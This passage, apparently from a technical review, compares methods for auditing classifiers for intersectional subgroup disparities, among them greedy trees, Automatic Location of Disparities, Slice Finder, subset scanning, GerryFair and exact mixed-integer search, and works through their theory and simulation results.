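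*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) points out that the "interaction only" model also contains single effects. An effect of size 1 that requires both variants amounts to an average effect of 0.5 for each, by the formula above with k = 2. Forests did better on another model with an equally strong interaction but single effects three times as large, probably because the single effects helped them find the right variants.

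### The merged staircase property

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) establishes which patterns a greedy tree can learn from a reasonable amount of data. The analysis covers predictors that are yes-or-no, independent and evenly balanced, and outcomes that depend on only a few of them. Any such outcome is an average plus the effects of single predictors and the interactions between them. The pattern has the merged staircase property if these effects and interactions can be ordered so that each adds at most one new predictor. Abbe and colleagues introduced the property in 2022 to study neural networks.

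| Effects present | Merged staircase property |
|---|---|
| Race; race with gender | Yes: gender is the only new predictor in the interaction |
| Race; gender; race with gender and age | Yes: age is the only new predictor in the interaction |
| Race with gender | No: both predictors are new |
| Race; gender with age | No: gender and age are both new |

The first pattern shows that a tree can find an interaction even if one of the predictors involved has no effect alone. The tree first splits by race, because outcomes differ by race, and then finds that the gender gap differs between the races. With the last pattern, a tree would report the disparity by race but probably miss the interaction between gender and age. This could mislead an auditor more than an empty report would.

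If the property holds and no effects happen to cancel exactly, the number of records that CART needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors. If it fails, the number grows exponentially. For a pure interaction between two of d predictors, Tan and colleagues prove that a greedy tree leaves, on average, at least a share 1 − c of the variance in the true rates unexplained as long as

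number of records ≤ 2^(c(d − 1)/2 − 2),

where c is any number between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, at least half the variance remains unexplained up to about 1,200 records if there are 50 predictors, and up to about 7 million if there are 100.

The proof starts by removing one of the two relevant predictors from the data. The outcome is then unrelated to all the remaining predictors, so the tree chooses them in an essentially random order. One person's path from the root to a leaf has only about log₂ n splits, where n is the number of records, so it is unlikely to include the other relevant predictor if the number of predictors, d, is large. With both relevant predictors back in the data, the chance that the path includes either one is at most 2(log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1). For 10,000 records and 100 predictors, this bound is 31%.

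The result holds for any stopping or pruning rule, even if the outcomes contain no noise. It applies to every tree that scores each predictor only by its own relationship with the outcome in the node, including conditional inference trees. But the formula guarantees failure only when there are many predictors. With 30 predictors, it guarantees failure only if there are at most 38 records, and with three predictors it gives no guarantee for any number of records. A greedy tree may still fail with more records, but the theorem does not prove that it will.

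A small added effect can also make a hidden interaction easier for a tree to find. In one of Tan and colleagues' simulations, adding a single effect only a fiftieth as large as the interaction removed the exponential growth. The tree still needs enough records to detect the small effect, and that number grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. An imbalance between real groups could provide such an effect, but an auditor cannot count on it.

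A diluted disparity has the merged staircase property, because each of its conditions has an effect on its own. A greedy search such as CART still needs many records to find it. According to Tan and colleagues' bounds, each additional condition roughly quadruples the number of records CART needs, but only doubles the number needed by a tree that optimises all its splits together.

### Forests and optimised trees

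The theorem extends to forests of greedy trees, with a weaker guarantee. For a noise-free pure interaction and 100 predictors, it guarantees that a forest leaves at least half the variance unexplained only up to about 1,300 records, compared with 7 million for a single tree. Simulations suggest that forests still perform poorly with far more records. Blum and colleagues simulated six predictors, two with a pure interaction and four with single effects. An ordinary random forest trained on a million records had a larger error than two modified forests trained on 5,000.

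Random forests usually consider only a random subset of the predictors at each node, which forces some trees to use predictors they would otherwise ignore. Blum and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem. In the six-predictor simulation, the forest did best when it considered all the predictors at every node.

Choosing all of a tree's splits together avoids this limit. Tan and colleagues prove that the number of records such trees need grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors, whether or not the merged staircase property holds. However, finding these trees takes more computation. With 50 yes-or-no predictors, there are about 120,000 possible trees with two full levels and about 640 billion with three. Modern programs rule out many of them without checking each one, but the computation required still limits the depth and the number of predictors.

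### How Automatic Location of Disparities works

ALD keeps the greedy tree and relies on randomness to make the first split. Its inputs are the logged data and a choice between two measures, statistical parity and equalized odds. The procedure has the following steps:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
2. Grow 25 conditional inference trees on the first half. Give each tree a different random sample of 63.2% of that half.
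3. At each node, draw a random subset of the K predictors. The subset contains √K predictors, rounded up, so it has two of three or eight of 50.
4. Test whether each predictor in the subset is related to the outcome, using a permutation test. Choose the predictor with the strongest relationship and split it where the two sides differ most. Stop if every p-value is above 0.1.
5. Collect the leaves of all the trees. Each leaf is a candidate subgroup, described by the conditions on the path to it.
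6. In the second half of the data, compare each candidate with everyone outside it, using a chi-squared test.
7. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, rank the significant subgroups, and report the top ones, by default three.

Dividing the data in step 1 prevents the search from inflating its own results, because the second half played no part in choosing the subgroups. For statistical parity, let P and N be the numbers of positive and negative outcomes, with the subscript G for the subgroup and R for the rest of the n people in the second half. The test statistic is

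χ² = n (P_G N_R − N_G P_R)² / [(P_G + N_G)(P_R + N_R)(P_G + P_R)(N_G + N_R)].

In the two-by-two example, the second half would contain about 5,000 people. The subgroup of race 1 and gender 1 would have 375 positive and 875 negative outcomes, and the rest would have 2,125 and 1,625. This gives a chi-squared of about 267, far more than chance would produce, so the subgroup would easily pass the final test if one of the trees had produced the right leaf.

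For equalized odds, ALD tests false positives and false negatives separately and combines the two p-values by Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. The printed formulas for these two tests appear to contain an error. A test of false positive rates should count only people whose true outcome is negative, but the formula also counts people whose true outcome is positive.

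The search uses a cruder target for equalized odds than the later tests do. When von Zahn and colleagues analyze this measure, they give the trees an outcome of 1 for an error of either kind and 0 for a correct prediction. If a subgroup has many extra false positives but equally fewer false negatives, its overall error rate is ordinary, so the trees could miss it even though the later tests would have flagged it.

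The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni's. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most i/m times the chosen level, and reports every subgroup up to that rank. With 100 candidates and a level of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0005 to qualify alone, but ten subgroups qualify together if the tenth p-value is at most 0.005. The correction is meant to limit the expected share of chance findings among the reported subgroups, while Bonferroni's limits the probability of reporting any.

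The auditor can rank the results by confidence, with the smallest p-values first, or by magnitude, with the largest disparities first. A modest disparity in a large group can have a smaller p-value than a severe one in a small group, so the two rankings can put different groups at the top. Von Zahn and colleagues recommend ranking by confidence for organisations worried about the legal risk of any disparity, and by magnitude for finding the worst-affected people.

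The instructions for the package, by von Zahn, Hinz and Feuerriegel (2022), state that the software searches every column except the outcome, the prediction and the true label, unless the user names a smaller set. An auditor who loads a file with 50 predictors and keeps the defaults will search all 50. This differs from the paper, which says that the default search is limited to legally sensitive predictors.

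### The two simulations

Von Zahn and colleagues tested ALD on two kinds of artificial data, each with 10,000 people and three predictors: race, gender and age. They drew 100 random datasets for each setting. They counted a run as a success if the reported subgroups contained no irrelevant predictor and any cuts on age were within 3.6 years (5% of the age range) of the true ones.

The first simulation had a favoured age band and a separate difference by race. All the methods found the racial difference. ALD located the age band more often than the other two methods, whether the researchers varied the size of the disparity or the width of the band. One of them, the multivariate subset scan, which searches sets of values instead of growing a tree, matched ALD only at a disparity of about 0.3. The other, an adapted version of Chouldechova and G'Sell's parameter instability tree, found the correct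 cuts in less than 15% of runs.

The second rival's result hardly depended on the size of the disparity, so the tree probably rarely selected age. The standard permutation test tends to miss a band like this because it compares averages. ALD uses the same kind of test, but its 25 trees give it many chances to select age through a random imbalance. Once a tree has selected age, its search for the best cut finds an edge of the band.

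The second simulation used the two-by-two pure interaction, with the disparity ρ between 0 and 0.5. ALD found the combination of race and gender more often than either of the other two methods, although its success rate dropped when the disparity was very small.

These comparisons do not show how the rival methods perform in their original form. Von Zahn and colleagues changed the subset scan's scoring function from prediction errors to statistical parity, and the scan had to treat each year of age as a separate category. They also replaced the parameter instability tree's test with a standard one so that the tree could examine a single dataset. This removed the named sensitive attribute, which had let the original tree find some pure interactions. The adapted version is essentially a single conditional inference tree. A third method, based on linear models, found none of the disparities,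 and von Zahn and colleagues left it out of the main results.

### Why the single trees failed

A separate experiment kept the rest of ALD but replaced its trees with a single conditional inference tree, a single CART tree, a single CHAID tree (an older method that also uses chi-squared tests) or a random forest of 25 CART trees. Only the standard version located the pure interaction. CHAID did better at finding the age band when the disparity was small or the band was narrow, but worse over the whole range.

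The single trees failed, as expected from the theory. The CART forest also failed, which is more surprising because it had as many trees as ALD and also used random subsets. Its stopping rule is a likely explanation. The CART trees could keep splitting to a depth of eight, as long as each leaf had at least 100 people, so most of their leaves probably included meaningless conditions on age. Such a leaf counted as a failure even if its rule also included race and gender. A conditional inference tree usually stops once it has separated the four cells, because no significant difference remains.

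The first split still has to happen by chance. At the root, an ALD tree tests two of the three predictors. If each has a 10% chance of passing the threshold by accident, about 19% of trees will split. To isolate the right cells, a tree that splits must choose race or gender first (a 2/3 chance) and draw the other at the next node (also 2/3). The chance of both is 0.44, so about two of the 25 trees should isolate the right cells (25 × 0.19 × 0.44). One is enough, because ALD tests the leaves separately, whereas an ordinary forest averages its trees. For the same reason, Tan and colleagues' limit on a forest's average prediction does not apply directly to ALD, though their limit on single paths applies to each tree.

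### From three predictors to fifty

Von Zahn and colleagues state that ALD works in "low- or high-dimensional settings", but they don't test this for a pure interaction. Both simulations use three predictors, and the analyses of real data use at most five.

A rough calculation indicates what would happen with more. Suppose a pure interaction involves two of K predictors, and a tree does split at the root. Noise selects one of the right pair with a chance of about 2/K. Further down either branch, the random subset contains the partner with a chance of ⌈√K⌉/K, where ⌈√K⌉ is √K rounded up. If the partner is available, its gap is so large that the tree will almost certainly choose it. The chance that the first two splits along a branch use the right pair is therefore about

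(2/K) × (⌈√K⌉/K).

The last two columns treat the trees as independent and assume that they all split.

| Predictors, K | Chance for one tree | Chance that at least one of 25 trees succeeds | Trees needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | Over 99% | 6 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 88% | 36 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 47% | 119 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 15% | 467 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 5% | 1,497 |

These figures are too low in some respects, because the second branch and deeper splits give a tree more chances to find the pair. But a tree that finds the pair late has already added irrelevant conditions to the rule, which makes the subgroup smaller and would count as a failure in von Zahn and colleagues' simulations. The figures are too high in other respects, because some trees will not split at all and the trees are not independent. They all use the same half of the data, so if an irrelevant predictor happens to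 be related to the outcome in that half, many trees will choose it.

Studies of ordinary random forests also found that interactions become harder to detect as predictors are added. *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* (Winham, Colby and colleagues, 2012) simulated 500 people with a disease and 500 without it, and increased the number of genetic variants from 10 to 1,000. The chance of detection fell faster for variants that interacted than for variants that acted alone. With many variants, the forests mainly picked up the effects of single variants.

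Blum and colleagues measured the average squared prediction error on a pattern that was almost a pure interaction, in samples of 500 people. Predicting the average for everyone gave an error of about 2.1 to 2.2.

| Method | 4 predictors | 10 predictors | 30 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.34 |
| Random first split, then a greedy one | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Interaction forest | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

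The random forest lost much of its advantage over the simple average as irrelevant predictors were added. The other two methods, which choose splits differently, lost far less. ALD was not tested, but its trees choose one predictor at a time, as the random forest's do.

The number of predictors matters less for a diluted disparity because the relevant predictors have real gaps. If the sample is large enough, a tree that draws one of them will tend to choose it over the irrelevant ones. ALD is therefore better suited to finding such disparities in wide datasets than one might infer from the table for pure interactions.

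### More trees and random first splits

The simplest remedy is to grow more trees. The user can set the number, and Von Zahn and colleagues report that ALD finishes within seconds on a desktop computer, so 500 trees should still be practical. But more trees also produce more leaves to test, which makes the correction stricter. The method also needs many more trees when a gap appears only in a combination of three predictors, and not in any single predictor or pair. With 50 predictors, a similar calculation gives each tree about a 0.0004 chance of success, so a 95% chance overall would take nearly 8,000 trees.

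Deliberately making the first split at random is more efficient than waiting for a test to pass by accident. The second method in the table above splits a node on a random predictor, splits each part greedily, and repeats this with other random first splits. It then keeps the attempt with the greatest combined gain. With 50 yes-or-no predictors and 30 attempts, there is about a 71% chance that at least one first split uses a member of the right pair. The greedy second splits can then find the other member, provided they can choose from all the predictors.

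Interaction forests divide a node by two predictors at once. They can separate one quadrant from the other three, or two opposite quadrants from the other two, as in the two-by-two example. But a subgroup made of two opposite quadrants is harder to describe. Its description would be "race 1 and gender 1, or race 2 and gender 2", so an auditor would have to divide it again before reporting it.

### Look-ahead

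A look-ahead search judges each possible first split by how well the tree can predict after splitting further. In Gao and colleagues' version, the program tries each split, grows an ordinary CART tree in both parts, and chooses the split whose complete subtree has the smallest error. In their simulation with one pure interaction and ten predictors, this reduced the unexplained variance from about 0.26 to 0.06. With three pure interactions, the unexplained variance fell from about 0.60 to 0.37, out of a total of 0.75.

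When there were no interactions, look-ahead did slightly worse than ordinary CART on new data. Gao and colleagues prove that their full method never has a larger error on the data used to grow the tree, but this does not guarantee better predictions for people outside that data. According to *LABS* (2026), Murthy and Salzberg found in 1995 that look-ahead can make classification trees worse, an effect they called pathology. A wider search has more opportunities to fit noise, so an auditor who uses it still has to check the subgroups on separate data.

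Looking one level further ahead is practical if the predictors are yes-or-no. With 50 of them, the program must evaluate about 4,900 second splits at the root, instead of 50 first splits. Continuous predictors multiply the number of candidate splits, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that the amount of computation grows combinatorially with each further level. Gao and colleagues reduce the work by training a second model to estimate how useful each split will be. This saves time only if there are many candidate splits, because the second model also takes time to train.

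Their method may still miss a pure interaction among three predictors. After the program forces a split on one of them, the other two form a pure interaction within each part, so splitting on either one alone does not improve the fit of the ordinary CART tree below.

A depth limit can also prevent a tree from isolating a pattern that its search could otherwise find. *MotherTree* (2026) tests trees on interactions of up to five predictors, mixed with distractors that are each informative alone. If the tree has only as many levels as the interaction has predictors, every split on a distractor uses a level that the interaction needs. In an audit, splits on an obvious disparity by one predictor could likewise use up the levels needed to find an intersectional one. The auditor could reduce this risk by allowing more levels, but the leaves would contain fewer cases.

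### Testing pairs directly

An auditor concerned mainly with pairs can test them without a tree. Fifty yes-or-no predictors form 1,225 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. A computer can calculate an interaction contrast for each pair almost instantly. After a Bonferroni correction for 1,225 tests, about 150 people would usually be enough to detect a contrast as large as the one in the two-by-two example. A greedy tree given 50 predictors and 1,200 people can still leave half the variance unexplained.

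Tan and colleagues note that Loh's GUIDE algorithm can find a pure interaction between two predictors because it tests pairs of predictors when it chooses a split. They describe an extension that tests combinations of up to k predictors, but the computation at each split grows with the number of predictors raised to the power k. This extension would still miss a pure interaction among more than k predictors.

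Direct tests work less well with continuous predictors, because the auditor has to choose cuts for both predictors in each pair, and a poor cut can hide the interaction. After finding a significant contrast, the auditor would also have to check which of the four cells fares badly, and by how much, to identify the subgroup.

The number of combinations rises quickly beyond pairs. Fifty predictors form 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four, and each set of four divides people into 16 cells. *GAMETES* calls an interaction "strict" if no smaller set of its predictors gives any information about the outcome, so only a search that considers the whole set at once can reliably find one. But a strict interaction among three or four predictors would require even more exact offsets than the two-by-two example. An auditor with a limited sample will therefore usually do better to test all pairs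 and devote the remaining effort to diluted disparities, which leave at least a small gap that can guide a tree's splits.

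## How do trees compare with other ways of searching subgroups?

A tree sorts people into leaves that don't overlap, and it is built one split at a time, with no revision of earlier splits. Other search methods drop one or both of these restrictions. Most need more computation, and several require the auditor to group ages and incomes into bands or to name the sensitive attributes in advance.

### Listing subgroups and pruning the list

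The most direct alternative is to test all subgroups with one condition, then all those with two, and so on. These subgroups can overlap, so the results can include both women over 60 and the residents of a district where some of those women live. To save time, the program prunes the list by ruling out some subgroups and skipping every narrower one inside them.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe a program of this kind, Slice Finder, in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. It compares the losses in a subgroup S with everyone else's through the effect size

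φ = √2 × (L_S − L_rest) / √(σ²_S + σ²_rest),

where L is the average loss and σ² is the variance of the losses. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The program flags a subgroup if φ reaches a threshold T and the difference is statistically significant. It then adds a condition to each subgroup it has not flagged, skips any result that lies inside a flagged subgroup, and stops once it has found as many as the user wants.

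The threshold can determine whether this search finds an intersectional disparity. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the classifier was wrong for 30% of older women and 10% of everyone else. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the search runs as follows.

| Subgroup | Error rate inside; outside | Effect size | With T = 0.4 | With T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20%; 10% | 0.28 | Not flagged, so extended | Flagged |
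| Older people | 20%; 10% | 0.28 | Not flagged, so extended | Flagged |
| Older women | 30%; 10% | 0.52 | Flagged | Never tested |

At the lower threshold, the program reports women and older people but never tests older women, the group that causes both disparities. A tree would go on to split the women by age. Chung and colleagues prefer large subgroups with short descriptions, and their pruning rule favors these, but it can hide the worst-affected people within a larger group.

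A pure interaction does not cause this problem. In the two-by-two example, no single race or gender reaches the threshold, so the program then tests every pair. If a negative outcome counts as a loss of 1, people of race 1 and gender 1 have an effect size of 0.56.

SliceLine, the program that Debelak compared with FairTree, prunes more cautiously. It rules out a subgroup only for reasons that also apply to every narrower subgroup inside it, according to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025). The simplest such reason is size. Suppose the 1,000 people live in 50 districts of 20 people each, and the minimum size is 50. After testing the 54 single conditions, SliceLine discards all 50 districts. Any combination that includes a district has at most 20 members, so SliceLine also skips those 400 subgroups and tests only the four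 combinations of sex and age. It ranks the remaining subgroups by a score that weighs their errors against their size.

Some programs save more time by choosing which subgroups to extend first. One version of *AutoSlicer* (2022) starts with those that have the smallest p-values and stops after a set number of rounds. This version could have the same weakness as a greedy tree, because it may stop before combining the predictors in a pure interaction.

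*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) presents DivExplorer, which uses frequent pattern mining to list every combination of attribute values that occurs often enough in a dataset. Each combination defines a subgroup, and DivExplorer calculates its divergence, which is the subgroup's average outcome minus the average for the whole dataset. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) explains that this calculation can leave some people out. For false positive rates, for example, it ignores everyone whose true outcome is positive.

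Pastor and colleagues also use Shapley values to divide a subgroup's divergence among its conditions. A condition's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the conditions could join the rule. The overall error rate is 15%, and it is 20% for women, 20% for older people and 30% for older women. "Female" adds 5 percentage points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after "older", so its share is 7.5 points, and "older" has the same share. A tree would split on one of the two first, more or less by chance.

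All these programs need continuous predictors to be divided into bands, so the analyst again has to choose cut-offs. Using narrow bands only partly solves this problem. A program that treats each ten-year age band as a separate value will report "60 to 69" and "70 to 79" as two smaller subgroups, whereas a tree can find the single cut at 60.

Chung and colleagues compared their search method, Slice Finder, with a CART tree grown on the classifier's mistakes. In artificial data with two predictors, they chose random subgroups, some overlapping, and flipped each member's true label with 50% probability. Slice Finder identified the affected people more accurately than the tree did, partly because a tree that has split on one predictor has difficulty reporting a subgroup defined only by the other. On census data, both methods easily found ten subgroups, with similar effect sizes.

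### Scanning one predictor at a time

Subset scanning covers a larger family of subgroups, because each condition can combine several values, as in "under 30 or over 60, and living in district 3, 8 or 41". Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, use it to find people whose risk scores are too low or too high. Their statistic compares two explanations for the outcomes in a subgroup S. Either each person's predicted probability pᵢ is right, or everyone's true odds are q times the predicted odds. The statistic is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods, at the value of q that fits best:

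F(S) = max over q of [ log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ) ],

where yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and both sums run over the members of S. Suppose 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20%, but the outcome occurs in 30 of them. The best q is about 1.7, and F is 2.8. With 1,000 people and the same rates, F would be 28, so it rewards both large subgroups and large errors.

The scan improves a subgroup step by step:

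1. Start with some subgroup.
2. Choose a predictor and drop any condition on it, keeping the conditions on all the others.
3. Find the set of that predictor's values that gives the highest F.
4. Repeat with the other predictors until a full round brings no improvement.

Step 3 is fast because, for any fixed q, F is a sum over people, so each district raises or lowers F by a fixed amount, regardless of which other districts are in the set. The program can therefore sort 50 districts and compare only 50 sets, instead of more than 10¹⁵.

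Each step finds the best set for one predictor, but the search can get stuck at a subgroup that it could improve only by changing two predictors at once. Repeating the search from random starting points reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Zhang and Neill tested the scan on artificial data with four predictors of six values each. They raised the log-odds of the outcome by 1.5 for 100 people and compared the scan with lasso, a regression method that selects a few terms from a long list, here all the interactions of two to four predictors. Lasso detected this increase more often when all 100 people shared one combination of two or three values. When the 100 people were spread across several related combinations, the scan detected it in about 60% of runs and lasso in about 25%. With eight related combinations of three values, the scan's subgroup contained on average 75% of the affected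 people, and 80% of its members were affected. The figures for lasso were 35% and 45%.

The comparison did not include a tree. Zhang and Neill say that a tree may split an affected subgroup across several branches, which is plausible when the subgroup consists of several districts and age bands.

### Does scanning miss combined disparities?

Von Zahn and colleagues argue that scanning misses disparities that arise from a combination of attributes, and their adapted scan did find the two-by-two pattern less often than ALD. But with so few predictors, the search procedure gives little reason to expect the scan to miss the pattern. Suppose every predicted probability is 0.5 and the scan starts with everyone. Neither race shows a real gap, but the scan keeps whichever race has the slightly higher rate in the sample, say race 1, even if the difference isn't significant. Within race 1, the rates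 are 0.3 for gender 1 and 0.7 for gender 2, so the scan keeps gender 2. Starting with only one gender leads to a correct cell just as quickly.

Age is a more likely cause of the poor result. The scan treated each of the 73 ages as a separate category, and each cell of race and gender has only about 34 people of any one age. Under Zhang and Neill's scoring function, chance alone would make the scan drop about eight ages from the correct cell. A result such as "race 1 and gender 2, except people aged 23, 31 and 47" would then count as a failure, even though it names the right race and gender. Zhang and Neill's optional penalty for complicated subgroups would make such results less common. This explanation is uncertain, because von Zahn and colleagues used a different scoring function.

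The claim could still hold for datasets with many predictors. With 50 predictors, noise might lead the scan to restrict several irrelevant ones first, and each restriction leaves fewer people in whom the real pattern could appear. Zhang and Neill's simulations do not settle this, because they changed the odds in one direction only, so the affected values should also show small gaps on their own.

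### Conditional Bias Scan

A scan for wrong risk scores can overlook a subgroup that fares worse than similar people of another race or sex. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2026) adapted the method to this question in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*. In their Conditional Bias Scan, the auditor names a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a measure of fairness. For false positive rates, the program keeps only defendants who did not reoffend and then takes these steps:

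1. Estimate how likely each person is to belong to the class, given the other predictors.
2. Give more weight to people outside the class who resemble its members, and use them to model the chance of a "high risk" label.
3. Apply this model to each member of the class, to estimate the chance of that label if membership made no difference.
4. Scan the class for the subgroup whose actual labels differ most from these estimates.

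Step 4 uses the same statistic F, with the estimates in place of the predicted probabilities. For continuous risk scores, the program instead takes the difference Δᵢ between each person's actual and expected log-odds. At the best-fitting shift, the statistic becomes

F(S) = (Σ Δᵢ)² / (2σ²|S|),

where |S| is the number of people in the subgroup and σ is the standard deviation of Δᵢ when there is no bias. The scan starts from a random subgroup and restarts many times, 500 times in an analysis of COMPAS. If the model in step 2 is wrong, the scan may mistake its errors for bias or miss a real one.

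In the 2023 version of the paper, Boxer and colleagues tested bias detection on 100 datasets that combined real COMPAS defendants with simulated outcomes and predictions. In each dataset, they made the predictions too high for a random subgroup of a random protected class. They measured accuracy as the number of people in both the true and the reported subgroup, divided by the number in either. All four versions of the scan were more accurate than GerryFair, which searches with linear regression, and Multiaccuracy Boost, which looks for groups with inaccurate predictions to correct those predictions. The other two methods came close only when the bias affected the entire class. Accuracy generally fell as the biased subgroup involved more predictors.

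The versions that compare error rates also flagged subgroups whose predictions were well calibrated but whose true rate of reoffending was higher. An auditor who thinks calibration is enough would call these false alarms. The simulations included no tree, so they do not show whether the scan would outperform FairTest, which also starts from a named attribute.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

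GerryFair comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), who set out its theory in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their opening example is an extreme case of the two-by-two pattern, in which a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

Kearns and colleagues measure a disparity by multiplying the subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. In the milder version, with rates of 0.3 and 0.7, each cell scores 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. The weighting keeps tiny groups from dominating the search, but the subgroup with the highest score may not contain the people who fare worst. A 40-point gap that affects 1% of people scores 0.004, less than a one-point gap that affects half of them.

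Finding the worst subgroup is provably essentially as hard as agnostic learning, the task of finding a good prediction rule when no available rule is perfect. A subgroup with an unusual acceptance rate helps predict the classifier's decisions. In the milder two-by-two example, always guessing "accept" is right half the time, while guessing "reject" for people with both race 1 and gender 1 and "accept" for everyone else is right 60% of the time. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than a constant guess identifies a subgroup with a disparity.

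Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve this problem quickly for every dataset, even if subgroups are defined only by conditions joined by "and". This result applies to the hardest cases, when subgroups can have any number of conditions. If an auditor considers at most three conditions per subgroup, the time needed to check every subgroup grows with the cube of the number of possible conditions. Computation is a bigger obstacle than data, because under the size-weighted measure the number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of yes-or-no attributes.

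In practice, GerryFair fits linear regressions that predict the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes. The subgroup consists of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes passes a threshold. Kearns and colleagues ran it on 1,994 American communities with 18 attributes related to race, such as the share of each racial group and its average income. These continuous attributes don't have to be divided into bands, but the subgroup is defined by a formula with up to 18 weights, which is much harder to read than a tree's leaf.

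Linear regression also fails on the paper's opening example. Acceptance does not depend on race or gender alone, so both receive a weight of zero, apart from noise. A linear rule could describe Black women by giving one point for each attribute and requiring two, but the regression would not lead the auditor to that rule. The auditor would have to add a column for each combination, which means listing the combinations beforehand.

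### Exact search

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues use an exact solver instead. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025), they compare a subgroup's share of the accepted people with its share of the rejected:

discrepancy = | P(S | Ŷ = 1) − P(S | Ŷ = 0) |.

In the milder two-by-two example, people with both race 1 and gender 1 make up 15% of the accepted and 35% of the rejected, a discrepancy of 0.20. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prove in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that this discrepancy always equals Kearns and colleagues' measure divided by the product of the overall acceptance and rejection rates, which here is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.5). Since the divisor is the same for every subgroup, the same subgroup is worst under both measures.

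Mixed-integer optimisation uses yes-or-no variables to record whether each condition is in the rule and whether each person belongs to the subgroup. Constraints exclude anyone who fails a chosen condition and enforce a minimum subgroup size. The solver divides the possible rules into branches and discards a branch once it can prove that nothing in it beats the best subgroup found so far. When it finishes, the result is provably the worst subgroup in the sample, even if the disparity appears only when conditions are combined. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) offers this search as a Python toolkit.

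The guarantee covers only the chosen measure, the sensitive attributes the auditor supplies and the bands used to divide continuous ones. It also applies only to the sample, so the worst subgroup could still be due to chance. The solver returns one subgroup, while a tree shows several.

Němeček and colleagues compared the solver with GerryFair on five sets of Californian census records, with 4 to 12 sensitive attributes and samples of 50,000 people. They looked for disparities in the true outcomes instead of a classifier's decisions. For subgroups defined by conditions joined by "and", the solver proved its answer optimal in every dataset. The largest dataset had about 56 million such subgroups, few enough for a program to check one by one in about a minute at a million tests a second. The solver's exact search would therefore be more useful on data with more attributes.

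For a fairer comparison with GerryFair, the solver also searched for subgroups defined by weighted sums. It did not reach a proven optimum within 10,000 seconds, but it consistently found notably larger disparities than GerryFair, and could do so within five minutes. It had an advantage because it sometimes started from GerryFair's own answer. Still, the result matters for anyone who uses GerryFair to certify a classifier, because a heuristic's failure to find a disparity is weak evidence that there is none.

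### Generating combinations

Xu and colleagues train a neural network to propose combinations of sensitive attributes. The network first learns which combinations occur in the data, and a second model learns to predict the classifier's loss for each. Further training makes the network produce each combination with a probability proportional to the exponential of its predicted loss. A combination whose predicted loss is higher by 1 should therefore appear about 2.7 times as often.

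Experiments compared the network with two decision-tree searches, on photographs with 20 yes-or-no attributes and online comments with 25. The network found far more high-loss combinations than the trees did, both among the combinations used for training and among those held back for testing. But the comparison counts only complete combinations, which specify every attribute. For the photographs, a tree leaf with three conditions leaves 17 attributes open and so covers 131,072 complete combinations. For an auditor who wants a short description of who is affected, one such leaf may be more useful than hundreds of complete combinations.

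The network can also propose combinations of attributes that nobody in the data has, which a tree cannot do. For these combinations, the auditor has only a predicted loss and no people on whom to check it. Xu and colleagues used such combinations as prompts for generative models, which often produced biased text and images, but this is not evidence about the classifier under audit.

### Finding the worst-served patients first

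The methods so far look for a description of a subgroup and then measure the model's performance on its members. AFISP, the method in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), reverses this order. It estimates each patient's expected loss from predictors that the user selects. It then collects the patients with the highest expected losses and shrinks this set until the model's performance within it falls below an acceptable level. In the paper's hospital example, that happened when the set contained the 10% of patients with the highest expected losses.

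AFISP then trains a random forest to distinguish these patients from the rest, and extracts rules that recur across its trees. It keeps a rule if performance among all the patients who meet it is significantly below the acceptable level and the effect is large enough. The rules can overlap. If no rule meets these criteria, the auditor can still see from the poor performance of the worst 10% that a problem exists.

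Subbaswamy and colleagues ran AFISP and Slice Finder on the same hospital model, with 91 predictors and 60,998 hospital stays. Slice Finder examined 34,716 subgroups with at most two conditions and flagged 748. AFISP reported 13, all among the 748. Many of the 748 contained largely the same patients. The shorter list takes less time to review, but it can omit a subgroup that matters.

The researchers also simulated data with ten yes-or-no predictors and one faulty subgroup defined by two of them. They reported that, over 50 runs, Slice Finder found the subgroup 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%, with a p-value of 0.073 for the difference. Those percentages match the midpoints of the confidence intervals for 49 and 43 successes, or rates of 98% and 86%. They can't be the success rates themselves, because any success rate over 50 runs is a multiple of 2%. With 49 and 43 successes, the same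 test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so Slice Finder's advantage is probably larger and clearer than they reported. AFISP was faster, and its running time grew much more slowly than Slice Finder's as the researchers increased the number of predictors from 25 to 5,000.

The simulated fault affected only one combination, so each of its two predictors also showed a gap on its own. AFISP may be less effective at finding a pure interaction, where neither predictor shows a gap on its own, because its rules come from the same kind of forest that performed poorly on such patterns in Blum and colleagues' simulations.

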